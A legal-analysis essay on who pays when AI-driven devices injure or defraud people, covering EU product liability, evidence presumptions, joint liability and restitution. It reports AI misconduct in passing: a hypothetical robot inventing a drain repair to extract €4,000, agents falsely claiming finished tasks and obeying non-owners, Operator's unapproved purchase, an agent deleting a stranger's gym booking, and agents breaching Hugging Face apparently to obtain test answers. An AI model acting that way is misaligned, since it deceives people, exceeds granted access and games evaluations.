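Volunteers lose the directive's exemption for free, open-source software if they charge for it, or if they require users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If the exemption applies and an owner installs volunteers' firmware without the manufacturer's consent, the visitor may have no one to sue under product liability law. The visitor would then have to claim against the owner or try to prove that a volunteer was negligent.

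This is hard on the visitor, but making volunteers strictly liable would probably reduce the supply of free software without increasing compensation, since few of them could pay €90,000. The owner also chose to try the firmware on a machine in a house with guests.

The Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach. It does not apply to individuals who contribute code to open-source projects they are not responsible for. Foundations and other organisations that provide long-term support for open-source software meant for commercial use must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot be fined.

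### After support ends

A manufacturer's duty to issue patches can end before its liability does. Suppose it first supplies a robot in January 2028 and supports it for eight years. Its duty to patch under the Cyber Resilience Act ends in January 2036, but the directive allows claims until January 2038, ten years after the robot reached the market. If the company can still send updates in 2037, the robot is within its control, and it could be liable for failing to send a patch that the Act no longer required.

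This is less contradictory than it sounds, because strict liability often makes companies pay for harm from lawful decisions. But it gives the manufacturer a reason to shut down its update system as soon as support ends, since being able to send updates keeps the robot in its control. A court might not accept a loss of control that the manufacturer arranged to avoid liability. The visitor could also argue that the public is entitled to expect a robot to remain safe for its expected lifespan.

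The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals encourage manufacturers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will continue it. Manufacturers might hesitate, because authorising another company's updates would keep the robot within their control and could make them liable for that company's mistakes.

Once the ten years are over, the visitor cannot start a claim under the directive unless the injury was slow to appear, in which case the limit is 25 years. An ordinary update does not restart the period. If the manufacturer sends bad firmware in the eleventh year, the visitor would normally have to prove negligence.

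### The American duty to warn after sale

American law puts more weight on warnings. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller can be liable for failing to warn people about a danger that becomes apparent after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have warned them. Courts consider whether the seller knew or should have known of a substantial risk, whether it could identify the people who needed a warning, whether they could act on it, and whether the risk justified the burden of warning them. Not every state recognises this duty.

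The rule developed for products such as machine tools, whose makers often did not know who owned them ten years later. A robot maker with a list of 50,000 connected devices can reach every owner within minutes at almost no cost. Bryant Walker Smith argues in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014) that companies' obligations after the sale could grow considerably as they gain more information about their products and more control over them.

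So far the duty is mainly to warn, not to repair. The *Restatement* makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall or the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. An American manufacturer that discovered the stair problem might meet this duty by telling owners to keep the robot downstairs, even if it could have fixed the firmware that night. That limit made sense when a repair meant bringing thousands of machines back to a workshop, but it is harder to defend when the repair is a download. If the manufacturer did send a fix and the fix made the robot more dangerous, the visitor could sue for negligence in the usual way.

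## Proving the cause and dividing the loss

What happened at the top of the stairs determines whether the manufacturer, the firmware updater or the owner has to pay, but the visitor may remember only a blow from behind. The camera images, the motor commands and the record of which firmware was running may exist only on the manufacturer's servers. An engineer who can interpret them may charge a good part of what the claim is worth.

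The cause is even harder to trace when AI systems delegate work to each other. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several others, which copy protected material on a large scale. The request was harmless and nobody told any system to copy anything, so the copying is hard to connect to a person's decision.

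### Getting the manufacturer's records

Once the visitor has sued, Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive requires the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds if the visitor presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Medical records, the date of the update and a statement from someone who saw the fall would probably be enough.

The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a disk of raw sensor readings may not be enough. Under the recitals adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling the evidence it has. If the records contain trade secrets, the court can restrict who sees them. The manufacturer could also seek disclosure, for example of phone records that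 show whether the visitor was texting on the stairs.

Article 9 doesn't cover everyone who has evidence. If the visitor sues only the manufacturer, national law decides whether the owner, who has the robot, must let an engineer inspect it. National law also governs disclosure before a lawsuit starts, when the robot may still be recording over its old data. A sensible lawyer would therefore write immediately to everyone involved and ask them to keep their evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, more than a dozen US state attorneys general similarly asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

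The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) objects in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the new disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure, under which parties generally don't have to supply their opponents with evidence. It also warns that companies will have to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. The German bill had its first reading in March and is planned to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026).

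The traditional German principle suits a dispute over a timber delivery, which both sides can inspect, much better than it suits the visitor's claim, where only the other side recorded the fall down the stairs. Requiring a plausible claim should stop most speculative requests for evidence, though companies will still have to pay for the paperwork.

### What a court can presume

The visitor has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but Article 10 allows courts to presume the defect or the link in five situations. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, and the last column gives examples of what it might argue.

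| What the visitor shows | What the court presumes | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer did not disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Independent tests found this robot safe on stairs |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect | The rule did not apply to this type of robot |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect | The robot was standing still and the visitor backed into it |
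| The robot was defective, and such a defect typically causes such an injury | A causal link | The visitor slipped before the robot arrived |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is too difficult to prove, or both | The records are clear enough for an ordinary expert to find the cause |

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A laundry robot that drives into a visitor seems nearly as obvious, if everyone agrees that it did. If they don't, the visitor again needs the records.

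A manufacturer that kept no records has nothing to disclose, so it might seem better off than one that kept good ones. The recitals partly prevent this by presuming a product defective if it lacks a means of recording its operation, but only where the law requires one. The EU's AI Act requires one for high-risk systems, but those rules don't apply yet, and a laundry robot may not count as high-risk.

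The presumption for difficult cases is probably the most useful one for victims of learning machines. Suppose the records show the robot turning towards the visitor half a second before the impact, and no engineer can say why its software made it turn. The visitor doesn't have to explain how the AI works if there are good arguments that doing so would be too difficult, and those arguments needn't amount to proof. The visitor still has to show that a defect is likely. That should be easy if six other robots with the new firmware knocked people over in the same week, when the normal figure for all 50,000 robots is five a year.

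The directive doesn't define "likely". The recitals contrast it with national standards of proof that often require a high degree of probability, as Germany's does. In Ireland, though, claimants already win if their case is more likely than not to be true. If "likely" means the same thing, this presumption gives an Irish visitor almost nothing. For it to help, Irish courts may have to accept less than an even chance.

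### Inferring fault from the accident

Common-law judges were drawing similar conclusions long before robots existed. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what the warehouse staff had done wrong, but the court let him rely on the accident itself as evidence of carelessness, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows without it. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

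Anat Lior thinks the same reasoning works for AI. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," she told Axios. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she argues, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. Such inferences matter more in the United States than in the EU, because most American victims will have to prove negligence if Ryan Calo is right that courts there will seldom hold AI makers strictly liable.

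Lior's example is easy because everybody knows that a car should stop at a red light. No comparable rule governs how a robot should pass a guest on a landing. The traditional inference also requires that the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm. One company may control everything about a driverless taxi, but the household robot has an owner, a manufacturer and perhaps a separate company that updates its firmware. The turn that caused the fall doesn't show which of them was careless.

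In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the Supreme Court of California relaxed the requirement of control. A patient had woken from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious and couldn't know who had hurt him, the court expected the doctors and nurses to explain what had happened. The visitor could ask for the same treatment, but unlike a hospital team working together in one room, the robot's owner and manufacturer may never have spoken to each other.

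### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew, would have extended rules on disclosure and presumptions to negligence claims. Its articles, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems even before a lawsuit, if the victim had asked for it and been refused. Courts could also have ordered people to preserve evidence. If a defendant disobeyed either kind of order, the court would have presumed that they had breached a duty of care.

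The proposal would also have helped claimants who could prove carelessness but couldn't show how it had affected the machine. Suppose a cleaning company skips the robot's monthly sensor check, and the robot then hits someone. The claimant would have had to show that the company broke a duty meant to prevent such injuries, that the omission was reasonably likely to have influenced what the robot did, and that the robot's action caused the injury. The court would then have presumed that the skipped check caused the robot's action, unless the company rebutted that presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if this causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

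Private users would have had more protection. The presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had failed to set those conditions when they were required and able to. It would probably have applied to an owner who installed unofficial firmware, but probably not to one who merely failed to watch the robot.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI liability directive, shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects were not good before the summit either. In May, the European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's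 *AI liability directive*. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025. The Commission said that it foresaw no agreement and would consider whether to make a new proposal, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

A year later the debate has resumed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to revive the withdrawn rules, and that a Green member remarked that nobody praises a phone charger as innovative when it blows up at home.

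The existing product rules cover exploding chargers, but not claims against a careless user or claims by a victim who has only lost money. For those claims, the visitor and the neighbour depend on national law, without the directive's help on evidence.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the wall of a house in Katy, Texas, killing Martha Avila, 76, in the front room. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Less than a week after the crash, Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued him and Tesla. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that their petition repeated his claim that an automated system had been on.

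By then Tesla had published a different account. Its head of AI software wrote on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and reached 73 miles an hour, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 23 June. On 15 July the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates serious accidents, released its preliminary findings. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), not Autopilot, and had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles an hour where the limit was 30.

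Without the car's data, a jury might have had little evidence except the driver's word. According to Fortune (2026), the findings suggest that the software was not to blame, which seems the natural reading. But the NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause, and a record of the pedal's position doesn't show why the pedal was down. The family can still argue that a car with these sensors shouldn't accelerate to 70 towards a house, whoever is pressing the pedal. Tesla would answer, as it did in *Benavides*, that the driver had overridden the system.

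Tesla could discuss the data within four days, while the family waited about three more weeks for an independent agency to confirm it. The data helped Tesla in this case, but in *Benavides* the company had denied that some of the crash data existed. A company that can find records this quickly when they help it deserves little sympathy when it says that unhelpful ones are hard to locate.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

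Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who accept the records from arguing instead that nobody is liable because the AI acted on its own. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the harm, which covers owners as well as manufacturers and firmware updaters.

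The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence had succeeded before the legislature acted. It cites a Canadian case as an example of an attempt. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The tribunal understood the airline to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including fees.

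Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the ban as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes amendments of 2 September 2025 which made clear that defendants keep their other defences. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault. Claimants still have to prove every part of their case.

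Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's statement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). It is simple, but its power is doubtful, because a manufacturer that can no longer say "the robot did it by itself" can still say "nobody could have foreseen that the robot would do it". The statute allows this form of Matthias's argument. The law may matter more when a jury divides the blame. The mock jurors described earlier gave 15% of the fault to an AI system. A Californian defendant probably can't ask real jurors to do that, because they can consider only the fault of other people and entities.

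### Dividing the €90,000

Suppose the cause is now clear. A specialist firm wrote the firmware update, and the manufacturer approved it without testing it on stairs. The owner saw the robot lurch on the landing the day before and used it anyway. A court holds the manufacturer 50% responsible (€45,000), the specialist firm 30% (€27,000) and the owner 20% (€18,000).

English courts divide the loss as they think just and equitable, considering how far each party was responsible, and no formula produces such percentages. Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing a causal graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved. It would include each system's observable features, such as its safety design, as evidence of how much care people took. The graph could show that the untested update mattered more than the owner's decision to keep using the robot, but a judge would still have to decide how much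 more.

The manufacturer's and the updater's shares come under the directive, because both companies supplied part of a defective product. The owner's share comes under national negligence law, which the directive does not change. The visitor can therefore use the directive's presumptions against the two companies but has to prove the owner's carelessness in the ordinary way.

Article 12 makes the manufacturer and the updater *jointly and severally liable*, so the visitor can demand the whole €90,000 from either, rather than having to collect a share from each of the three parties. The manufacturer can't deduct the owner's 20%, because a third party's part in causing the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. English, French and German law generally make the owner liable for the whole sum too when several people's wrongs cause the same injury. The visitor can't collect more than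 €90,000 in total.

The table shows who bears the loss after the parties have settled up among themselves. It assumes that an insolvent updater pays nothing.

| Situation | Rule | Manufacturer | Updater | Owner | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | Either | €45,000 | €27,000 | €18,000 | €0 |
| The updater is insolvent | Shares only | €45,000 | €0 | €18,000 | €27,000 |
| The updater is insolvent | Joint and several | €64,286 | €0 | €25,714 | €0 |
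| The visitor is 10% at fault | Either | €40,500 | €24,300 | €16,200 | €9,000 |
| The visitor is 10% at fault and the updater is insolvent | Shares only | €40,500 | €0 | €16,200 | €33,300 |
| The visitor is 10% at fault and the updater is insolvent | Joint and several | €57,857 | €0 | €23,143 | €9,000 |

The choice of rule changes the final figures only if somebody can't pay. In that case, the rows for joint and several liability follow the German Civil Code, under which the remaining debtors cover the insolvent one's share. The manufacturer and the owner divide the missing €27,000 in the ratio of 50 to 20, so the owner pays €7,714 more than the original share.

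If the visitor was looking at a phone on the stairs, a court may reduce the claim. A 10% reduction leaves €81,000, which the other three divide in the same proportions as before. But the court might make no reduction for a moment's inattention by a guest who had no reason to expect a robot.

Florida has largely abandoned joint and several liability in negligence cases, so Tesla owed only 33% of the compensation in *Benavides*. Texas keeps it mainly for defendants whose share is above 50%. Under the Texas rule, the manufacturer, at exactly 50%, would owe €45,000, and the visitor could not recover the insolvent updater's €27,000.

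The European rule seems clearly fairer between the manufacturer and the visitor, since only the manufacturer could have checked the updater's finances or required it to buy insurance. The rule is much harsher on the owner. One bad update could injure dozens of people and bankrupt both the updater and the manufacturer, and an owner who was 20% responsible would then owe the whole €90,000.

### Recovering the money from the others

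A party that pays the visitor more than its share can seek *recourse*, meaning repayment from the others. If the manufacturer pays €90,000 and everyone is solvent, it can recover €27,000 from the updater and €18,000 from the owner. Article 14 gives it a right to pursue the updater, though national law determines how. Its claim against the owner is based on national law alone, and that claim fails if the owner was careful and so owed the visitor nothing.

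Article 12(2) contains an exception for small software firms. A manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product cannot seek recourse from that company for a defect in the software if the manufacturer waived that right by contract and the software company was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market. In EU terms, that normally means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets, counting any linked companies.

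With such a waiver, the manufacturer would bear €72,000 of the visitor's loss and recover only the owner's €18,000. The waiver is meant to let small firms write software without risking ruin over one mistake. It also gives the manufacturer a good reason to test those firms' updates before approving them.

The waiver does not affect the visitor's right to sue the software firm for the full loss. If the visitor does so, the firm can recover €45,000 from the manufacturer and €18,000 from the owner, but it may still have to bear the €27,000 that the waiver was meant to spare it. A careful firm would therefore also ask the manufacturer to promise to reimburse it for anything it has to pay victims.

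## When a device defrauds someone or takes their money

The neighbour lost far less than the visitor but has a harder claim. Suppose the owner asked the robot to find a way to pay for a new boiler. The robot told the neighbour that a drain under both houses was about to collapse, and that the neighbour's half of the repair would cost €4,000. No such drain exists. The neighbour transferred the money the same evening.

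### Why fraud is harder to prove than injury

Unlike physical injury, fraud depends on someone's state of mind. A false statement is fraudulent only if somebody knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. The English rule comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to run steam trams, although it still needed official consent, which it mostly failed to get. The House of Lords held that this was not fraud, because the directors honestly believed what they said, even if they had no good reason to.

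The victim of a fraud must also show that someone meant them to rely on the statement, and no person meant the neighbour to rely on the story about the drain. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can intend anything, but nobody can sue the robot either way.

Victims often can't sue in negligence instead, because English courts seldom award damages for carelessness that only costs people money. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors cut a power cable and stopped work at a factory. The factory's owner recovered its losses on the metal that spoiled in the furnace, but not the profit it would have made on the batches it couldn't start. German law is similar unless the harm was intentional. French law is more generous, since in principle anyone whose fault costs another person money has to compensate them.

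The Product Liability Directive also excludes purely financial loss, so the manufacturer could be liable without fault to the visitor but not to the neighbour for the same firmware. Lawyers usually defend such limits because one careless act, such as cutting a cable, can cost thousands of people unpredictable amounts of money. That is a weak reason to deny the claim of a single neighbour who lost a fixed sum, especially when the €4,000 may still be in somebody's account.

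### When a person is behind the deception

If the owner made up the story about the drain and told the robot to repeat it, the robot only delivered the owner's lie, as a letter would. The owner committed fraud and owes the neighbour the €4,000, plus any other loss that followed directly from the fraud. A guest who gave the robot the same instruction would owe the same.

If a hacker took over the robot and used it to tell the story, the hacker owes the money, but the neighbour will probably never find out who it was. If the owner made the attack possible by ignoring a security patch, the owner could be liable for the visitor's injuries, but an English court would be unlikely to make the owner pay for a stranger's fraud. The neighbour is more likely to get the money back from their bank. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers tricked into making a bank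 transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half.

A manufacturer that designs a device to mislead people is liable for the deception. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the company had intentionally and immorally harmed a man who bought one. Volkswagen had to take the car back and refund the price, minus an amount for the distance he had driven. German law let him claim for a purely financial loss because the harm was intentional. A household robot's manufacturer would be in the same position if its engineers had deliberately trained the robot to invent emergencies.

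As far as anyone knows, nobody did that in the neighbour's case. The robot made a false statement while carrying out a harmless task. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour in AI agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on a computer. Twenty researchers tested the agents for two weeks. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not, and some followed instructions from people who were not their owners. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so the study shows that such failures happen but not how often.

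### Treating the device's words as its owner's

The neighbour might argue that the robot's statement was legally the owner's. The best-known decision on this kind of argument is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after the journey.

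The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and so treated its answer as the airline's own. It then applied the law of *negligent misrepresentation*, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline argued that the correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 with the discount, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees made up the rest of the award.

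The tribunal explained its finding of carelessness only briefly. It had no evidence about how the airline had tested the chatbot, and it seems to have inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer. If other courts did the same, a company would be liable for nearly every false statement its chatbot made to a customer who reasonably relied on it. In an email to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. That criticism is fair, but it is hard to see why an airline should be responsible for a false statement typed by an employee and not for one generated by its chatbot.

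The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects a similar result in England. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that businesses can't escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, but that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee. SCL reports that a person or company may be liable for a false statement if they "adopted, authorised or held out" the AI system's output.

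Unlike the airline, the owner is a private householder who never invited the neighbour to consult the robot. The neighbour's argument would be stronger if the owner had been sending the robot next door for months to arrange deliveries and borrow tools, because the neighbour could then reasonably take its messages as the owner's. Even so, since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), English law has generally held people liable for a careless statement only if they assumed responsibility for its accuracy, and few people do that for everything a household robot might say. As it becomes common knowledge that AI systems make things up, it also becomes harder for a victim to show that relying on one was reasonable.

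The neighbour's position is better if they paid the €4,000 under a loan or other contract with the owner. English law lets someone cancel a contract they made because of the other side's false statement, even if the other side believed it was true. If a court treats the robot's statement as the owner's, the neighbour can cancel the contract and get the money back without proving that anyone was careless.

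### Whose knowledge counts

Courts have already had to decide what a company knew when two computer programs made a deal without it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. One night in April 2017, a fault left the exchange with almost no normal offers. Its software then bought ether for two customers from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer had set its software to offer that price when the market was nearly empty. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

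The court held that the programs had made binding contracts, although no human knew about them at the time. It relied partly on an English case that held insurers to policies software had automatically issued for them. A robot that orders a boiler could bind its owner in much the same way.

Quoine argued that B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. The majority looked for this knowledge in B2C2's programmer, at any time from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. It would have been enough if he had known, or in some circumstances should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would accept such a price, and had set the price to exploit that. He didn't need to have foreseen the exact mistake. The court found that he had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. An email he sent the next morning about a "major" breakdown didn't prove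 that he had known in time, because the trades were already complete when he wrote it.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that he would have let a court set the contract aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

*Quoine* is about mistakes in contracts, so it applies to fraud only by analogy. The majority also emphasised that the programs were *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produces the same output. The programmer's intentions explain much of what such a program does, but much less of what a robot says when it composes its own sentences, because no person wrote the sentence about the drain.

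The majority's approach can still help if somebody knew about the general problem. Suppose the owner read in the robot's message history on Monday that it had invented an emergency to get money from someone else, and let it carry on because the boiler fund was growing. A court could well find that the owner had committed fraud if the robot deceived the neighbour on Tuesday, but probably couldn't if the robot had done so on Sunday, before the owner knew. The same would be true of a manufacturer whose engineers noticed the behaviour in testing and kept it because customers liked the results.

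If nobody knew, Mance's approach seems more suitable for learning machines, because it doesn't depend on what a programmer was thinking. The main objection is that traders need to know a completed trade will stand. But both sides in *Quoine* had chosen to let software trade for them without a final check, which the neighbour had not.

### Payments that nobody approved

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, but it also bought some. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, a tip and fees added $18.24, according to his column, which the NZ Herald also published. The AI Incident Database lists the purchase as unauthorised (*Incident 1028*).

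OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* described the agent as trained to hand control to the user when a task required payment details. But Fowler had logged it in to a grocery service that already had his card on file. OpenAI told him that Operator should also have asked him to confirm the purchase and had fallen short of its safeguards. This admission about the product was not an offer to accept liability, but it would be useful evidence in a claim.

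Fowler might have found it harder to get the money back from his card company. Under American law a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. But a purchase doesn't count as unauthorised if the buyer appeared to have the cardholder's permission, or if the cardholder benefited from it. Operator was logged in to Fowler's account, and Fowler received the eggs. It seems fairer to make the agent's developer pay for this kind of mistake than the shop or the bank, neither of which could have known that Fowler only wanted a price. ChatGPT's later agent mode asks permission before making a purchase, AARP reports, so a user who clicks "yes" will find it harder to blame the developer.

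In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the robot had found the neighbour's banking password and taken the €4,000 itself, the neighbour could claim a refund under this rule. But the neighbour made the transfer personally, and a payment can be authorised even if the reason for it was false.

The British reimbursement scheme was meant for people who are deceived into authorising a payment. But it applies only when "a person" has acted fraudulently or dishonestly, and a robot is not a person. If the neighbour lived in England, the bank could therefore argue that it owed a refund only if a hacker, rather than the robot, had invented the drain. It would be odd for the refund to depend on this, since the neighbour would have seen the same robot and heard the same story either way. The regulator could solve the problem by extending the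 scheme to deception by automated systems.

### Returning the €4,000

Gain-based restitution avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew or intended. The neighbour paid because of a mistake, and somebody received the money. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), a life insurer paid a widow because its directors had forgotten that her husband's policy had lapsed. Nobody suggested that the widow had done anything wrong, but the court held that an insurer in that position could recover the money even if it had been careless. The neighbour's gullibility doesn't prevent recovery either.

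The amount depends on what the recipient gained and sometimes on what they have done with it since. The table gives the likely results under English law.

| What happened to the €4,000 | Who should return it | How much |
|---|---|---|
| It is still in the owner's account | The owner | €4,000 |
| The owner innocently spent €1,500 of it on a holiday they would not otherwise have taken | The owner | €2,500 |
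| The owner used it for the usual mortgage payments | The owner | €4,000 |
| The neighbour sent it straight to a shop, for a boiler the robot had ordered for the owner | The owner, if the owner keeps the boiler | Up to €4,000 |
| It went to a hacker's account | The hacker | €4,000, if anyone can find the hacker |

The holiday reduces the debt because of a defence called *change of position*, which protects people who honestly spent the money in ways they otherwise wouldn't have. The mortgage payment doesn't reduce the debt, because the owner would have made it anyway and has saved €4,000 of their own money. The defence doesn't cover money the owner spends after learning where it came from. German law has a similar defence for recipients who are no longer better off.

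The House of Lords recognised the defence in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). A solicitor had taken money from his firm's client account and gambled it away at a London club. The club had acted honestly but still had to pay the firm about £150,000, a sum reduced to reflect the winnings it had paid him. The robot's owner is in a similar position, because it is no defence that somebody or something else took the money.

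Victims can sometimes recover their property even after it has passed from the first recipient to others. The Singapore Court of Appeal described a Canadian case in which the company Copytrack meant to send an investor some of its own digital tokens but mistakenly sent ether worth about C$400,000. The ether then passed to other people, but the Canadian court still allowed Copytrack to trace and recover it.

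A valid contract usually blocks a claim of this kind. Quoine's claim that B2C2 had made an unjust gain failed because B2C2 had received the bitcoin under contracts that were still valid. If the robot had persuaded the neighbour to sign a loan agreement, the neighbour would have to cancel it before making the claim. The neighbour can claim back half the cost of repairing a drain that doesn't exist without having to cancel a contract.

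If the neighbour also paid a €300 penalty for withdrawing savings early, they would need another kind of claim to recover it, because nobody gained that €300 from the robot's story.

Sometimes there is also nothing useful to give back. In August 2026 an Australian man, known only as Andrew, said he had asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. It then told him it couldn't put the person back. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal. Some people doubt the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products.

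If the story is true, Andrew moved up one place on the list and the stranger lost their place entirely. The people in second and third place also moved up, although they had nothing to do with it. Andrew couldn't help the stranger by leaving the list, because only the gym could put the stranger back. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio attributed the incident to the user's goal, the AI's autonomy and the booking system's weak controls. The stranger could complain to the user about the goal and to the gym or its software supplier about the controls, but has nobody to ask for compensation for the AI's autonomy.

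### Taking away an AI company's profits

So far, whoever received the victim's money has been the one to repay it. Some lawyers want to use the law of unjust enrichment against the companies that profit from harmful technology. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2024), in *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm*, argue that social media companies promote divisive and false content because it keeps people on their platforms, where they see more advertisements. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan expect more harm as long as the most harmful algorithms are also the most profitable, so they propose treating some of those profits as unjust. In *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (2025), they apply the idea to companies that train AI models on creative work without paying the creators or getting their consent. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI’s unauthorised use of protected data*, also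 see potential in such claims.

The idea suits devices that deceive many people out of small sums. Suppose a shopping agent invents discounts, and its developer makes an extra €20 from each of 100,000 customers. If one customer in a hundred sues and recovers €20, the developer pays €20,000 and keeps €1.98 million. It has a reason to fix the agent only if it would lose the whole €2 million. Gordon-Tapiero argues in *Unreal and Unjust* that the person who made a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording of someone) may be impossible to identify, while the company that developed the technology is easy to find and its profits are easier to measure.

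The proposal would do little for the neighbour, because the manufacturer made no money from the story about the drain. It is also hard to say how much of a company's profit comes from the harmful part of its product. A robot maker might earn €12 million a year from subscriptions, perhaps only a tiny part of it due to the robots' tendency to invent emergencies. If the profits exceed the victims' losses, someone also has to decide who should get the rest.

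American law is divided on claims to a defendant's profits. In *Unjust Enrichment in the USA*, Gergen highlights a decision against Facebook that let people seek the profits the company made by misusing their data, even if they couldn't show a loss. But in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that private claimants could not use the state's Unfair Competition Law to take a defendant's profits when the money had never been theirs. Jotwell explains that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also lost one of its main ways of recovering profits in 2021, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the section of the statute it had long relied on did not allow this.

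### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and says they accessed five customer datasets.

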